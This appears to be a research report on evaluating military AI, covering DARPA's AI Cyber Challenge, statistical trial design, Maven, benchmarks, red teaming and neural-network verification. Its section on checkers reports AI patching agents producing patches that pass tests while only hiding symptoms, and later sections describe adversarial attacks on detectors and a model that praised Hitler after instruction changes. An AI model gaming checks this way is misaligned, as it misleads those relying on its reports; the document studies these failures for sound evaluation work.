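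Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the code and records of all seven finalists. The systems differed, but most of them worked roughly as follows:

1. A language model reads the code and marks places where it may contain a flaw.
2. The model writes a short script that produces an input meant to trigger the flaw. A fuzzer, a tool that bombards a program with altered inputs, tries variations on it.
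3. The system runs the program on these inputs with a sanitizer switched on. This is extra code that stops the program and files a report when, for example, the program writes outside its own memory.
4. If the program crashes, a model reads the report and writes a patch.
5. The system rebuilds the program, runs the crashing input again and runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, the error goes back to the model, which tries again.

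The model can raise a hundred false suspicions at little cost, because those that never cause a crash usually go no further. (Three teams also let their systems patch some flaws without a crash, under stricter conditions.)

In the August 2025 final, the teams together found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The figures in the semifinal a year earlier were 37% and 25%. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. On average, a patch took 45 minutes and a task cost about $152. DARPA at first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so some accounts still give lower percentages. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, with patches for 12.

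The $152 is the average cost per success, not per repaired flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts a crash-triggering input, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a bundle of these as a success. It puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. That is about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched, although the seven teams duplicated much of one another's work.

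The language models contributed a lot. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same software under ideal conditions, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists found 22 that the fuzzer could not. Many of these were behind obstacles, such as a complicated file format, that random changes to an input almost never get past.

### What the checker misses

A crash is strong evidence of a flaw, but passing every test is much weaker evidence that a patch is correct. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple patching agents the crashing inputs and had two people review the results. One agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but the reviewers found no correct patch for 20 of them. The other agent's patches passed for 57 flaws, and the reviewers found no correct patch for 26 of those. Both agents used a model from February 2025,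 so current ones may well do better.

Some of the wrong patches hid the symptom. For example, an agent would put an arbitrary limit on an endless loop instead of repairing it. Another patch stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, an error that no test covered. The competition's organisers knew of this weakness and, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), checked the submitted patches by hand after the final.

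The finalists' own patches varied widely in quality. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the winner, Team Atlanta, got 84% of its patches right, while one team got 100% and another only 23%. The more accurate teams tended to add extra checks, such as testing a patch against several crashing inputs or fuzzing the repaired program for a few minutes. The scoring penalty for errors was small, and a team whose submissions were half wrong lost only about 6% of its score on that challenge. A wrong patch in a navy ship's control systems would do far more harm, so the best strategy for the competition could be a poor one for a navy.

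The absence of a crash is also poor evidence that code is safe. The organisers sent the teams 13 bug reports, five of them false, and asked which were genuine. A system that relied on matching reports to crashes could confirm true reports but could not reject false ones. Two teams that relied mainly on a language model's judgement could rule on every report, but one was right on only nine of the 13 and the other on ten.

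Reliability decided the ranking. Team Atlanta beat the runner-up, Trail of Bits, by 393 points to 219, largely because the systems in second and third place stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system reliably applying basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

The finalists have since moved from planted flaws to software in everyday use. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000 of the $1.4 million that DARPA and its partner agency had set aside for this work. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools, and Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. These operators often cannot easily test a patch on their customised equipment, and DARPA's programme manager said much of his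 discussion with them was about the tools' ability to validate patches.

Wider use has exposed a shortage of human checkers. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites a June 2026 tally in which Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to software projects, which had patched 97 of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* describes a shift during 2026 from worthless AI-written reports to genuine ones that arrive faster than volunteers can read them. The security inbox of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from about nine messages a month to about 70.

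Some projects now put experts between the model and the people who maintain the software. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. OpenAI and Trail of Bits run a similar scheme. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that, as of 25 October, the scheme had 1,995 findings and 679 written patches, of which 466 had been accepted. Even with engineers involved, Trail of Bits found 21 regressions (cases where a change damages something that worked before) among just over 130 accepted changes. By its own assessment, none of them broke a security protection.

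A staff that uses an unevenly reliable system needs a check that a machine can run, or enough people to keep up with the system's output. Schedules and fuel calculations often have such a check, because a program can confirm that no aircraft is in two places at once or below its minimum fuel. No program can confirm in the same way that a building is a headquarters, so people have to check that judgement, and they check less well under time pressure.

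### Bounded tasks and hostile opponents

Turek gave air combat as an example of a bounded task. When asked in the CSIS interview why DARPA had chosen it for early experiments with AI-flown fighter aircraft, he said that the air is in some sense less complicated than a road, because physics limits what an aircraft can do and a child is unlikely to run out in front of it. He called this an outsider's intuition, since he had not designed the programmes, and accepted that an enemy could still use tactics the software was not prepared for.

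Physical limits help by restricting where an opposing aircraft can go. A fighter flying at 250 metres a second and turning at 9 g, or nine times the force of gravity, has a turning radius of about 700 metres. At that speed, it can get no more than 1.25 kilometres from its present position in five seconds. A program can calculate all the places the opponent could reach, and engineers can simulate them. Physics limits pedestrians as well, but a car usually has less room than an aircraft and has to pass within a metre or two of people who could step into its path, so its software must infer what they intend.

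But physics puts far looser limits on what an enemy can make the sensors show. An opponent may jam the radar, release decoys or fire a type of missile that nobody has recorded. Unlike a pedestrian, an opponent will also repeat any manoeuvre that defeats the software. Turek's reason is therefore strongest for close manoeuvring against an aircraft already identified. It is weaker at long range, where a pilot depends on sensors to know what is there. DARPA's follow-on programme has moved to combat beyond visual range.

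Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, ranks the two activities in the opposite order. Sweeney, a US Air Force officer who wrote the paper at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls chess and Go tightly bounded because the rules are fixed and the players can see everything. He calls driving loosely bounded because most people follow the rules and what a driver sees is mostly accurate. He calls warfare unbounded because armies hide, disperse and act unpredictably to keep the other side from perceiving them accurately. The two views are compatible if Turek is describing one manoeuvre and Sweeney a whole battle, and a buyer should know which of these a system will face.

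Simulation doesn't remove the difficulty. A Go program can learn by playing against itself because the digital game is identical to the real one. CSIS argues that software playing against itself in a simulated war is as likely to learn to exploit flaws in the simulation as to learn useful tactics.

### Commercial or purpose-built models

General-purpose models complicate the choice of tasks because the same product can draft a leave form and suggest a target. Once it is approved for one task, people can easily start using it for the other.

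The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) argues that many safety warnings about language models are overblown. It disputes studies in which unmodified models, asked to handle international crises, escalated unpredictably and often went as far as nuclear war. In its own counter-study, simple instructions such as "be cautious" significantly reduced the escalation, and it argues that custom-built systems with safety controls would probably do better still. It also warns that excessive caution gives less scrupulous rivals an advantage.

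The counter-study undermines the claim that language models are bound to escalate. It is less reassuring about dependability, because if a few words can make a model less likely to escalate, a few others may make it more likely to. A lower average also doesn't show how bad the worst response could be. The study's authors are critical of vendors, however, rejecting claims that language models can immediately replace intelligence analysts and calling for independent vetting and phased deployment.

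Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, takes a much harder line. After the Pentagon awarded contracts to four developers of commercial models, she told DefenseScoop that, judging from public information and evaluation results, the models would probably fall short of the usual defence thresholds for critical uses. She also considers commercial models a much greater safety and security threat than purpose-built military ones. Her example was xAI's Grok, which praised Hitler after its developers changed its standing instructions. She argued that a supplier or intruder who can alter a model's behaviour that easily has too much control over the military systems that depend on it.

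That argument is strong on control, since a force that owns a fixed model can at least test the version it will use. It is weaker on reliability, since the Air Force's target-recognition program was brittle even though it was built for a military purpose. Khlaaf's central demand is an independent assessment of each supplier's claims, which is close to what the Council on Foreign Relations authors want. They disagree more over how much use should wait for that assessment.

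Sweeney starts from the task instead of the model, and would begin with work that is tedious but simple. In one of his examples, four fighters are guarding an important aircraft when their tanker moves. Two must stay on guard while the other two refuel, so someone has to recalculate how much fuel each pair must have when it leaves. The arithmetic is simple, but a busy pilot may use a rule of thumb instead. Sweeney would also try new tools first where little is at stake, so he would not use a new fuel planner for the first time on an ocean crossing. He supports his argument with an imaginary engineer and conceptual graphs, not trials. Still, his tasks do well on the five questions, because another program can often check the answer and the old method remains available.

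Several firms recommend models built for war. In Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*, Andrew Markoff of Smack Technologies said that commercial language models cannot do the detailed calculations of time and space that a large raid needs. Jason Rathje of webAI said that armed forces often want systems tuned to particular jobs, such as logistics or equipment maintenance. Sherman Williams, an investor, preferred a model that works on a broken battlefield network to one in a data centre that troops can't reach, even if the first is only 85% as capable. All three stand to gain if the Pentagon agrees, and the article gives no test results for their products.

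The point about networks is still convincing, because a force that loses its connection can no longer use a remote model. OpenAI has presented the same limitation as a safeguard, arguing that a cloud-only model cannot go directly into a weapon. The claim to greater reliability is harder to accept without evidence. Markoff observed that there is no "training set for World War Three", and his company lacks one just as its larger rivals do. Williams says many of the new firms adapt openly available models instead of building their own. A general-purpose model may keep its weaknesses after a firm retrains it on military material, so the label "military-specific" is no substitute for results on the buyer's own task.

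## Testing: what a trial can and cannot show

Military buyers learn whether a system works on their own task through test and evaluation, a formal process for measuring its performance in the laboratory and in realistic use. The US Air Force has tested aircraft this way for about 70 years. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) that the established methods do not transfer directly to AI, which learns from data, gives probabilistic answers and reveals little about how it reached them.

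The study committee found that the Air Force had not yet bought any modern AI through its standard process for major programmes, except possibly in classified programmes. Its AI work consisted of research projects, demonstrations and upgrades to existing systems, so its testers had probably had little practice with AI. The committee said that how much testing is enough depends on urgency, risk and what the users need, and it set no fixed amount. It also said that users will always compare a new system with how the old one performed without AI.

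### Designing the trial

A trial needs a written claim that its results could contradict. "The detector finds launchers" is too vague. A testable version might be that the detector marks at least 95% of launchers, and no more than one in 200 other vehicles, in images taken by a named sensor in clear air at stated angles. The testers should also define failure beforehand, or they may be tempted to settle doubtful cases in the system's favour.

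A demonstration usually lacks such a claim. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the Maven targeting programme, describes an attempt to put Maven's algorithms on drones. Developers showed that the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw the result in 2025. "Sometimes" could mean almost any success rate, and Manson says that automatic target recognition has not been successful on these drones.

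The claim also has to be specific about what was tested. The National Academies committee distinguishes three possibilities: a single component, such as a target detector; a complete system that people operate through a fixed interface, such as Maven; and a joint system in which person and machine share the work, such as a pilot and an aircraft. A trial of the detector alone does not test how well an analyst uses it. Trials of joint systems have to include people, and the committee warns that subtle mismatches between human and machine abilities are hard to anticipate or simulate.

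Next, the testers divide the operating conditions into cells. Two sensors, three kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and two viewing angles make 48 cells, and three levels of concealment raise that to 144. Few programmes can test them all. Engineers often use design of experiments, a set of methods for varying several factors in a planned pattern so that a modest number of runs can separate their effects. This avoids the problem with the Air Force's target-recognition test, in which too many things changed at once for anyone to find the cause. But using fewer runs means assuming that most factors don't combine in unexpected ways. That is risky for an unevenly reliable system, because a detector may cope with snow and with low sun but fail when they occur together.

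A random trial will contain too few rare and hard cases to measure how well the system handles them, so testers have to stage or collect more and then correct for the altered mix. Suppose the detector misses 2% of 500 launchers in the open and 40% of 500 under netting, which is 21% of the whole test set. If 5% of the enemy's launchers are under nets, the expected miss rate in the field is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%. The separate miss rates for open and netted launchers are more useful to a commander than either overall rate, because the commander can recalculate the expected rate when the enemy puts more launchers under nets.

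The testers should then give the same cases to trained people, with the same time and information. DARPA's Triage Challenge, a three-year competition for systems that find and assess casualties, included such a comparison. According to UA.News' *W USA zespół uniwersytecki wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie agencji obronnej*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, medics without robots found about half of the casualties the organisers had placed, while medics using the winning team's drones and robot dogs found all of them. The team also identified three casualties who at first seemed stable but were deteriorating from internal bleeding.

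This is strong evidence that the equipment helped in that setting, because the comparison was with medics rather than a score on a set of questions. It is weaker evidence for the autonomous software, since the team steered its machines by hand for nearly 40% of each run. Herschbach (2026) reports in *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* that actors and manikins played the wounded. DARPA's programme manager said that the teams' models still need testing on data from real trauma patients, because they were trained mostly on simulations.

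Scoring has to reflect how serious each error is. Suppose two detectors each make 20 mistakes in 1,000 images. The first confuses one type of launcher with another 20 times. The second does so 18 times and marks two ambulances as launchers. Both are 98% accurate, but the second detector's errors would put medical crews at risk. Testers can give each kind of error a weight before the trial, but should still report the worst errors separately.

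The weights depend on where the force will fight. Manson reports that planners have told her that, in a western Pacific war, an algorithm that detected a vessel but misjudged its type might be good enough in a declared zone that civilian ships had left, though not in a city. This argument assumes that the zone really is empty of civilians, and the force would still have to protect its own ships from misidentification.

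Finally, the developer should not see the test data. Even an honest developer who can check each new version against the test will tend to keep the one that happens to score best on it. Suppose a company builds 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and scores them on 200 images. Chance typically moves a score by about two percentage points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 94% on average, although it is no better than the rest. Related errors would shrink this gain, but a developer can also try far more than 20 versions.

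Some public bodies are building tests with this in mind. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the US standards agency NIST will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, recommends that the Pentagon lead its own tests instead of relying on ad hoc or vendor-run ones. Even secret tests become less reliable with repeated use, however, because a developer who receives a score after every attempt gradually learns which changes raise it. Testers therefore need a supply of new cases.

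### How many trials are enough

Suppose the detector fails on a fraction p of cases and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for a small p gives roughly p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

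The number of trials needed to support a claim rises in proportion to the claim's strength, and rises further if the testers accept one or two failures, as the table shows.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

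Small trials give little evidence of reliability. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight contest, according to the National Academies, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated one-on-one fights. The exact formula is more accurate than 3/n for so few trials, and it shows that five straight wins rule out only a loss rate above 45%, at 95% confidence. That calculation also assumes the fights were independent, but all five were against the same pilot in the same simulator. The contest showed that an agent could beat a good pilot, but it was too small to show much about how often it would.

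This method cannot practically show that a failure rate is very low. Testers would need three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error to support the aviation target of one such error per billion hours by trial alone. That would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for more than 340 years. Claims of such low rates need other evidence, such as a mathematical guarantee that extends beyond the tested cases.

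Requiring a perfect run also rejects good systems. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. One that fails 0.1% of the time has a 74% chance. A supplier who wants to be fairly sure of passing must therefore build a detector with about a tenth of the permitted failure rate, or persuade the buyer to run a longer test that allows some failures.

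Testing each operating condition separately takes many more trials. If a buyer wants to support a 1% limit on the failure rate in each of twenty conditions, 300 trials per condition come to 6,000. Even then, 95% confidence in each condition gives less confidence in all twenty together. If the true failure rate were 1% everywhere, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one condition got through its 300 trials without a failure by luck. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 600 failure-free trials per condition, or 12,000 altogether. But a buyer who ran only 300 trials across a mix of conditions could miss that one of the twenty was far worse than the others.

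All of these numbers hold only if the test images are independent, and that condition is easy to violate. Thirty images from one flight share the same sensor, light, ground and perhaps the same launcher. If the detector is right on the first image, it will probably be right on the other 29, so they add little information. The same is true of consecutive video frames, which are nearly identical.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of trials, n/[1 + (m − 1)r], where n is the total number of images, m is the number of images per flight and r is the correlation between results from the same flight. If a trial has 300 images, 30 from each of ten flights, and r is 0.3, the effective number is 300/9.7, or about 31. With no failures, the testers could then rule out only failure rates above about 10%, whereas 300 independent images would have let them rule out rates above 1%. If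 every image from a flight gave the same result, the effective number would be ten, and they could rule out only rates above 26%.

The remedy is to spend the budget on more places, days, sensors and crews rather than on more images from each. Three hundred images from 300 flights would be much better evidence than 3,000 from ten, but they would cost far more to collect. A contractor's large image count is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a test. The buyer should ask how many separate flights and sites produced the images, and whether the developer trained on other images from those flights or sites.

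### When targets are rare

Even a well-measured error rate can mislead if the proportion of targets in the test differs from that in the field. Sensitivity is the share of launchers that the detector marks, and specificity is the share of other vehicles that it leaves unmarked. Suppose both are 95%, and a region contains 10,000 vehicles, 50 of them launchers.

On average, the detector marks 47.5 of the 50 launchers (95%) and 497.5 of the 9,950 other vehicles (5%). Of these 545 alarms, 8.7% are correct. An analyst who takes "95% accurate" to mean that an alarm is 95% likely to be a launcher therefore overestimates the probability by a factor of about eleven.

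In a trial with equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, the same detector would have been right in 95% of its alarms. The share is lower in the field because there are 199 other vehicles for every launcher, and each could cause a false alarm. Testers must sample launchers heavily to measure sensitivity, so they should recalculate the share of correct alarms for the proportion of launchers expected in the field. If b is the proportion of vehicles that are launchers, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, that share is sb/[sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)].

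The formula also shows that lowering the false-alarm rate would help more than raising sensitivity. Raising sensitivity from 95% to 100% would add only 2.5 correct alarms and would not reduce the number of false ones. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5%. For nine in ten to be right, it would have to fall to about 0.05%. To support that figure by the 3/n rule, the testers would need about 6,000 independent vehicles with no false alarms.

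A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If another sensor, also with 95% sensitivity and specificity, checks all 545 alarms, it will confirm about 45 launchers and 25 other vehicles, so 64% of the confirmed alarms will be correct. This assumes that the two sensors make unrelated errors, but an inflatable decoy that causes a false alarm with one camera may well cause one with another.

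A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be valuable as a filter. This one reduced 10,000 vehicles to 545 and missed only two or three launchers. At two minutes per alarm, an analyst could check them all in about 18 hours. If the staff must choose targets within the hour, most alarms will go unchecked, and only about 8.7% of the unchecked vehicles on the target list will be launchers.

### Measuring confidence

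If the confidence scores were trustworthy, an analyst could use them to decide which alarms to check first. Testers measure this with calibration error. They sort the detections into groups with similar stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the proportion that was right:

calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of detections in group k, N is the total across all groups, aₖ is the proportion of group k that was right and cₖ is the group's average stated confidence. For example, 1,000 detections might be divided into three groups.

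| Stated confidence | Detections | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 300 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 200 | 60% | 5 points |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 10 percentage points. This figure depends on how the detections are grouped. With all 1,000 in one group, average confidence is 81% and accuracy is 73%, so the error falls to 8 points. The detector's underconfidence in the last group cancels some of its overconfidence in the others.

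A more dangerous cancellation can occur inside a group. Suppose that, of the 500 detections at 95% confidence, 400 came from the desert and were right 95% of the time, while 100 came from snow and were right 20% of the time. Together they give the 80% in the table. The detector's confidence is exactly right in the desert but 75 points too high in snow. Testers therefore need to measure calibration, like accuracy, separately in each condition. An operator who learned to trust the 95% scores during a summer exercise would have no warning that they are unreliable in snow.

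### The Maven comparison

The 2024 figures for Maven, about 60% against 84% for people, are still the best-known public comparison between a military recognition system and people. York (2024) relays them from Bloomberg in *NYT*, an article for the Kyiv Independent. York describes the task as soldiers and software identifying a tank, and gives Maven's figure in snow as 30%. Military Times refers instead to objects in general and to bad weather, so the exact task is uncertain from these secondhand accounts. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to support Ukraine, but York does not say who ran the comparison or who the soldiers were.

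The direction of the result is credible because it fits what happened when Maven reached a new theatre. Manson says the early models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The sizes of the gaps are harder to interpret without knowing the number of images. If the snow result came from 20 images, six correct answers would give 30%, but the true rate could plausibly lie between 12% and 54%. With 200 images and the same score, the range would narrow to about 24% to 37%.

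The published figures also lack a human score in snow, and they don't show how often the humans or the AI mistook something else for a tank. Part of the overall gap could come from the mix of conditions. If a fifth of the images showed snow, an overall score of 60% would mean about 67% on the rest.

The figures are an even weaker guide to Maven in 2026, because the software has kept changing. Manson describes staff in 2022 gathering more satellite images and asking technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of vehicles Russia had sent towards Kyiv. A system retrained this often can improve quickly, but it can also lose abilities it had before.

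*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, says that when special forces used early Maven software on drone video in Somalia, more than half of its detections were wrong. Even a fairly accurate detector can produce that result when targets are rare. The figure is a share of alarms, like the 8.7% above, so it can't be compared with the 60% for tanks. During one raid, the same software spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, which neither percentage would show.

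Outsiders are unlikely to get newer numbers. Kraus notes that the programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Officials have good reason not to publish the conditions in which a targeting system fails, since an enemy could use them. But secrecy means that claims of improvement since 2024 depend on the word of officials and suppliers, unless an independent tester with the right clearance has checked them.

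### Public benchmarks and the Pentagon's test harness

Buyers of general-purpose models often start from public benchmarks, which are shared sets of questions with a method of scoring. A benchmark can mislead a military buyer even if its scores are correct. Its questions are often on the internet, so developers may train models on them, deliberately or not. Most questions are also clean and complete, with one right answer, whereas a staff officer works from late, contradictory reports, some of which an enemy may have planted.

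CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* counted studies on benchmarks for language models in a large online archive of research papers. The number rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2% concerned defence, and most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks or biosecurity. That share is rough because it comes from a simple search of titles and abstracts. Still, a buyer who needs a model to plan fuel deliveries under attack is unlikely to find a public test for that task.

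CSIS recommends uplift studies, which compare the same task with and without AI, as a medical trial compares a treatment with a control. They would measure time saved, errors avoided or missions completed. Such a study can show that a model with an excellent score slows a staff down, because people spend longer correcting its drafts than they would writing their own. CSIS was promoting its own planned set of defence benchmarks, but the argument for uplift studies doesn't depend on whose tests the Pentagon adopts. Their drawback is that they need many trained staff, assigned at random, who could otherwise be doing their jobs.

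In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for an evaluation harness under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. A harness is software that connects to a model, runs it through tests and records the scores. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), it was to work on unclassified and classified networks and assess new models as companies released them.

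The request addressed several weaknesses of public benchmarks. The harness had to simulate failing networks, run automated attacks on the model, and let experts compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, quotes a further condition that it give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". The government also wanted benchmarks. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, these had to resist gaming, distinguish different levels of performance and set baselines with openly available models.

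Proposals were due on 24 March, but the Defense Innovation Unit does not appear to have announced a winner or published any results. The harness is probably easier to build than the benchmarks, since companies already sell similar software. Experts must write realistic cases for benchmarks for secret work, agree on the right answers and replace cases that leak or become outdated.

Evaluators also have little time. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon is adopting AI faster than it can evaluate it, and point out that its January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. A test harness could easily run 6,000 automatically scored trials in a month. If an expert had to spend ten minutes judging each answer, the same trials would take 1,000 hours for each model, or about six people working full-time for that month. In May the Pentagon raised the number of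 suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

### Opponents who look for failures

The 3/n rule assumes that cases arrive much as they did in the trial. It does not cover a deliberate opponent, because an enemy who finds a rare weakness can trigger it often. Testers therefore also need people who search for failures on purpose. Any failure these people find proves that a weakness exists, but finding none shows only that this team did not succeed with the time and money it had, and no formula turns that into a failure rate.

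In 2019 DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme on defences against such attacks. Its most lasting products are shared tools for testing. One is Armory, a platform that runs the same attacks against different defences under the same settings. GARD researchers also extended the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that IBM had started, and released APRICOT, a collection of about 1,000 photographs of real scenes containing printed patterns meant to mislead a detector. With common tools, researchers can compare defences fairly. They can also check whether a defence still works against an attacker who knows about it, a check that developers may overlook if they test only against older attacks.

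GARD did not settle how much these attacks matter in war, where the risk could be smaller or larger than laboratory results suggest. DARPA explains in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could inspect the model's inner workings. An enemy in the field may have neither advantage, but can interfere with more than the model. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the follow-on programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, sensors, stored data and communication links, and that earlier work had concentrated too heavily on the model.

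Bastian's programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests complete vehicles. It is building a red team of specialists in physical deception, attacks on AI, hacking and electronic warfare. A red team has permission to attack a system as an enemy would, so that the system's owners can improve it. DARPA's *SABER* says that the targets will be autonomous ground and air systems that forces could deploy within one to three years.

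*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out two nine-month exercises. In the first, an unmanned ground vehicle must cross difficult terrain to a goal while the red team tries to slow it by degrading its perception. The main measure is the vehicle's average speed. In the second, a small drone must complete a reconnaissance or strike mission, and the measure is how often it succeeds. Each exercise has four experiments, at the end of months one, three, six and nine, so the red team can learn from one and try again. The vehicles' owners supply them and support the tests, while a separate government group develops new techniques.

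Bastian chose two systems that differ in viewpoint, sensors and freedom of movement, hoping that methods which work on both will carry over to others, but two systems are a small sample to generalize from. The exercises also cover only AI that classifies what it senses, so their results will provide little evidence about language models.

The core measure of the red team's effectiveness is R = 1/(θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C). P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to be comparable, and the three weights θ add up to one. R rises as attacks do more damage or become faster or cheaper to produce. The targets for the second, third and fourth experiments are increases in R of 10%, 20% and 40% over the first.

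Suppose the weights are equal and an attack cuts the ground vehicle's speed from 10 kilometres an hour to six, so P is 0.6. If T is 0.8 and C is 0.7, R is 1/0.7, or 1.43. If the team later achieves the same slowdown with T at 0.5 and C at 0.4, R rises to 1/0.5, or 2, which meets the 40% target even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. A cheaper attack is more dangerous because more opponents could afford it. But someone deciding whether to field the vehicle would need P, T and C separately, and P for each kind of terrain.

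SABER's partners include US Cyber Command, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose staff Secretary Hegseth cut in 2025. Proposals were due in May 2025 and the programme is planned to last 24 months, so it could not finish before May 2027. DARPA does not appear to have published results from either exercise. Bastian's slides from March 2025 also list needs that the exercises alone won't meet, including a military test ground for attacks that combine physical and digital methods, and rules for certifying the teams that carry them out.

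## Proving behaviour: mathematical guarantees and checkable reasoning

Trials cover only the cases that someone runs, and no armed force can run the three billion flight hours that aviation's strictest target would require. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set. For example, a program that squares a number, adds one and divides by the result never divides by zero, because a square plus one is never less than one. That line of algebra covers every number, while a tester could run the program for years without trying them all.

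Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property for every input in a defined set. It has a good record with ordinary software. ARIA (2025), a British research-funding agency, credits DARPA's HACMS programme with proving a decade ago that formal verification can make software meaningfully secure. Programmers write every step of ordinary code and can state what each step should do. A neural network instead calculates with thousands or billions of numbers set by training. Nobody can say what most of those numbers are for, so engineers have had to develop other methods of proof.

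### Searching for a counterexample

To verify a network, an engineer defines a region of inputs, such as every combination of speed and distance within certain limits, and states what the output must satisfy throughout that region. A tool then searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in the region whose output breaks the requirement. The tool may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time without an answer.

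Trying inputs one at a time can find a counterexample but can't prove that none exists, so verification tools calculate with whole ranges of inputs. For example, suppose a toy network has one input x between 0 and 1, and its output is the sum of two internal units, max(0, x − 0.5) and max(0, 0.5 − x). The output is required to stay below 0.6. Each unit can reach 0.5, so bounding them separately shows only that the output is at most 1, which is not enough. But if the tool splits the range at x = 0.5, the first unit is zero in the lower half and the second is zero in the upper half. The output therefore can't exceed 0.5 in either half, which proves that the requirement holds for every x from 0 to 1.

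Units like these, which replace negative numbers with zero, are common in real networks. Each has two modes, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of modes. Practical tools split a region only where the rough bounds fail, and discard whole groups of combinations at once.

The field's best-known early result came from networks of that size. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues analysed an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that steers unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Its developers had replaced a table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. One requirement was that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead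 and approaching. Katz and colleagues proved many such properties, found inputs that broke others, and ran out of time on a few. MathWorks now includes the exercise in its commercial software as a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

### What current tools can handle

An annual competition shows how far verification has come since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe 13 tools and 3,618 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The table shows some of the networks.

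| Network's task | Parameters | Numbers in each input |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small images, using a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Small images, using a conventional network | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
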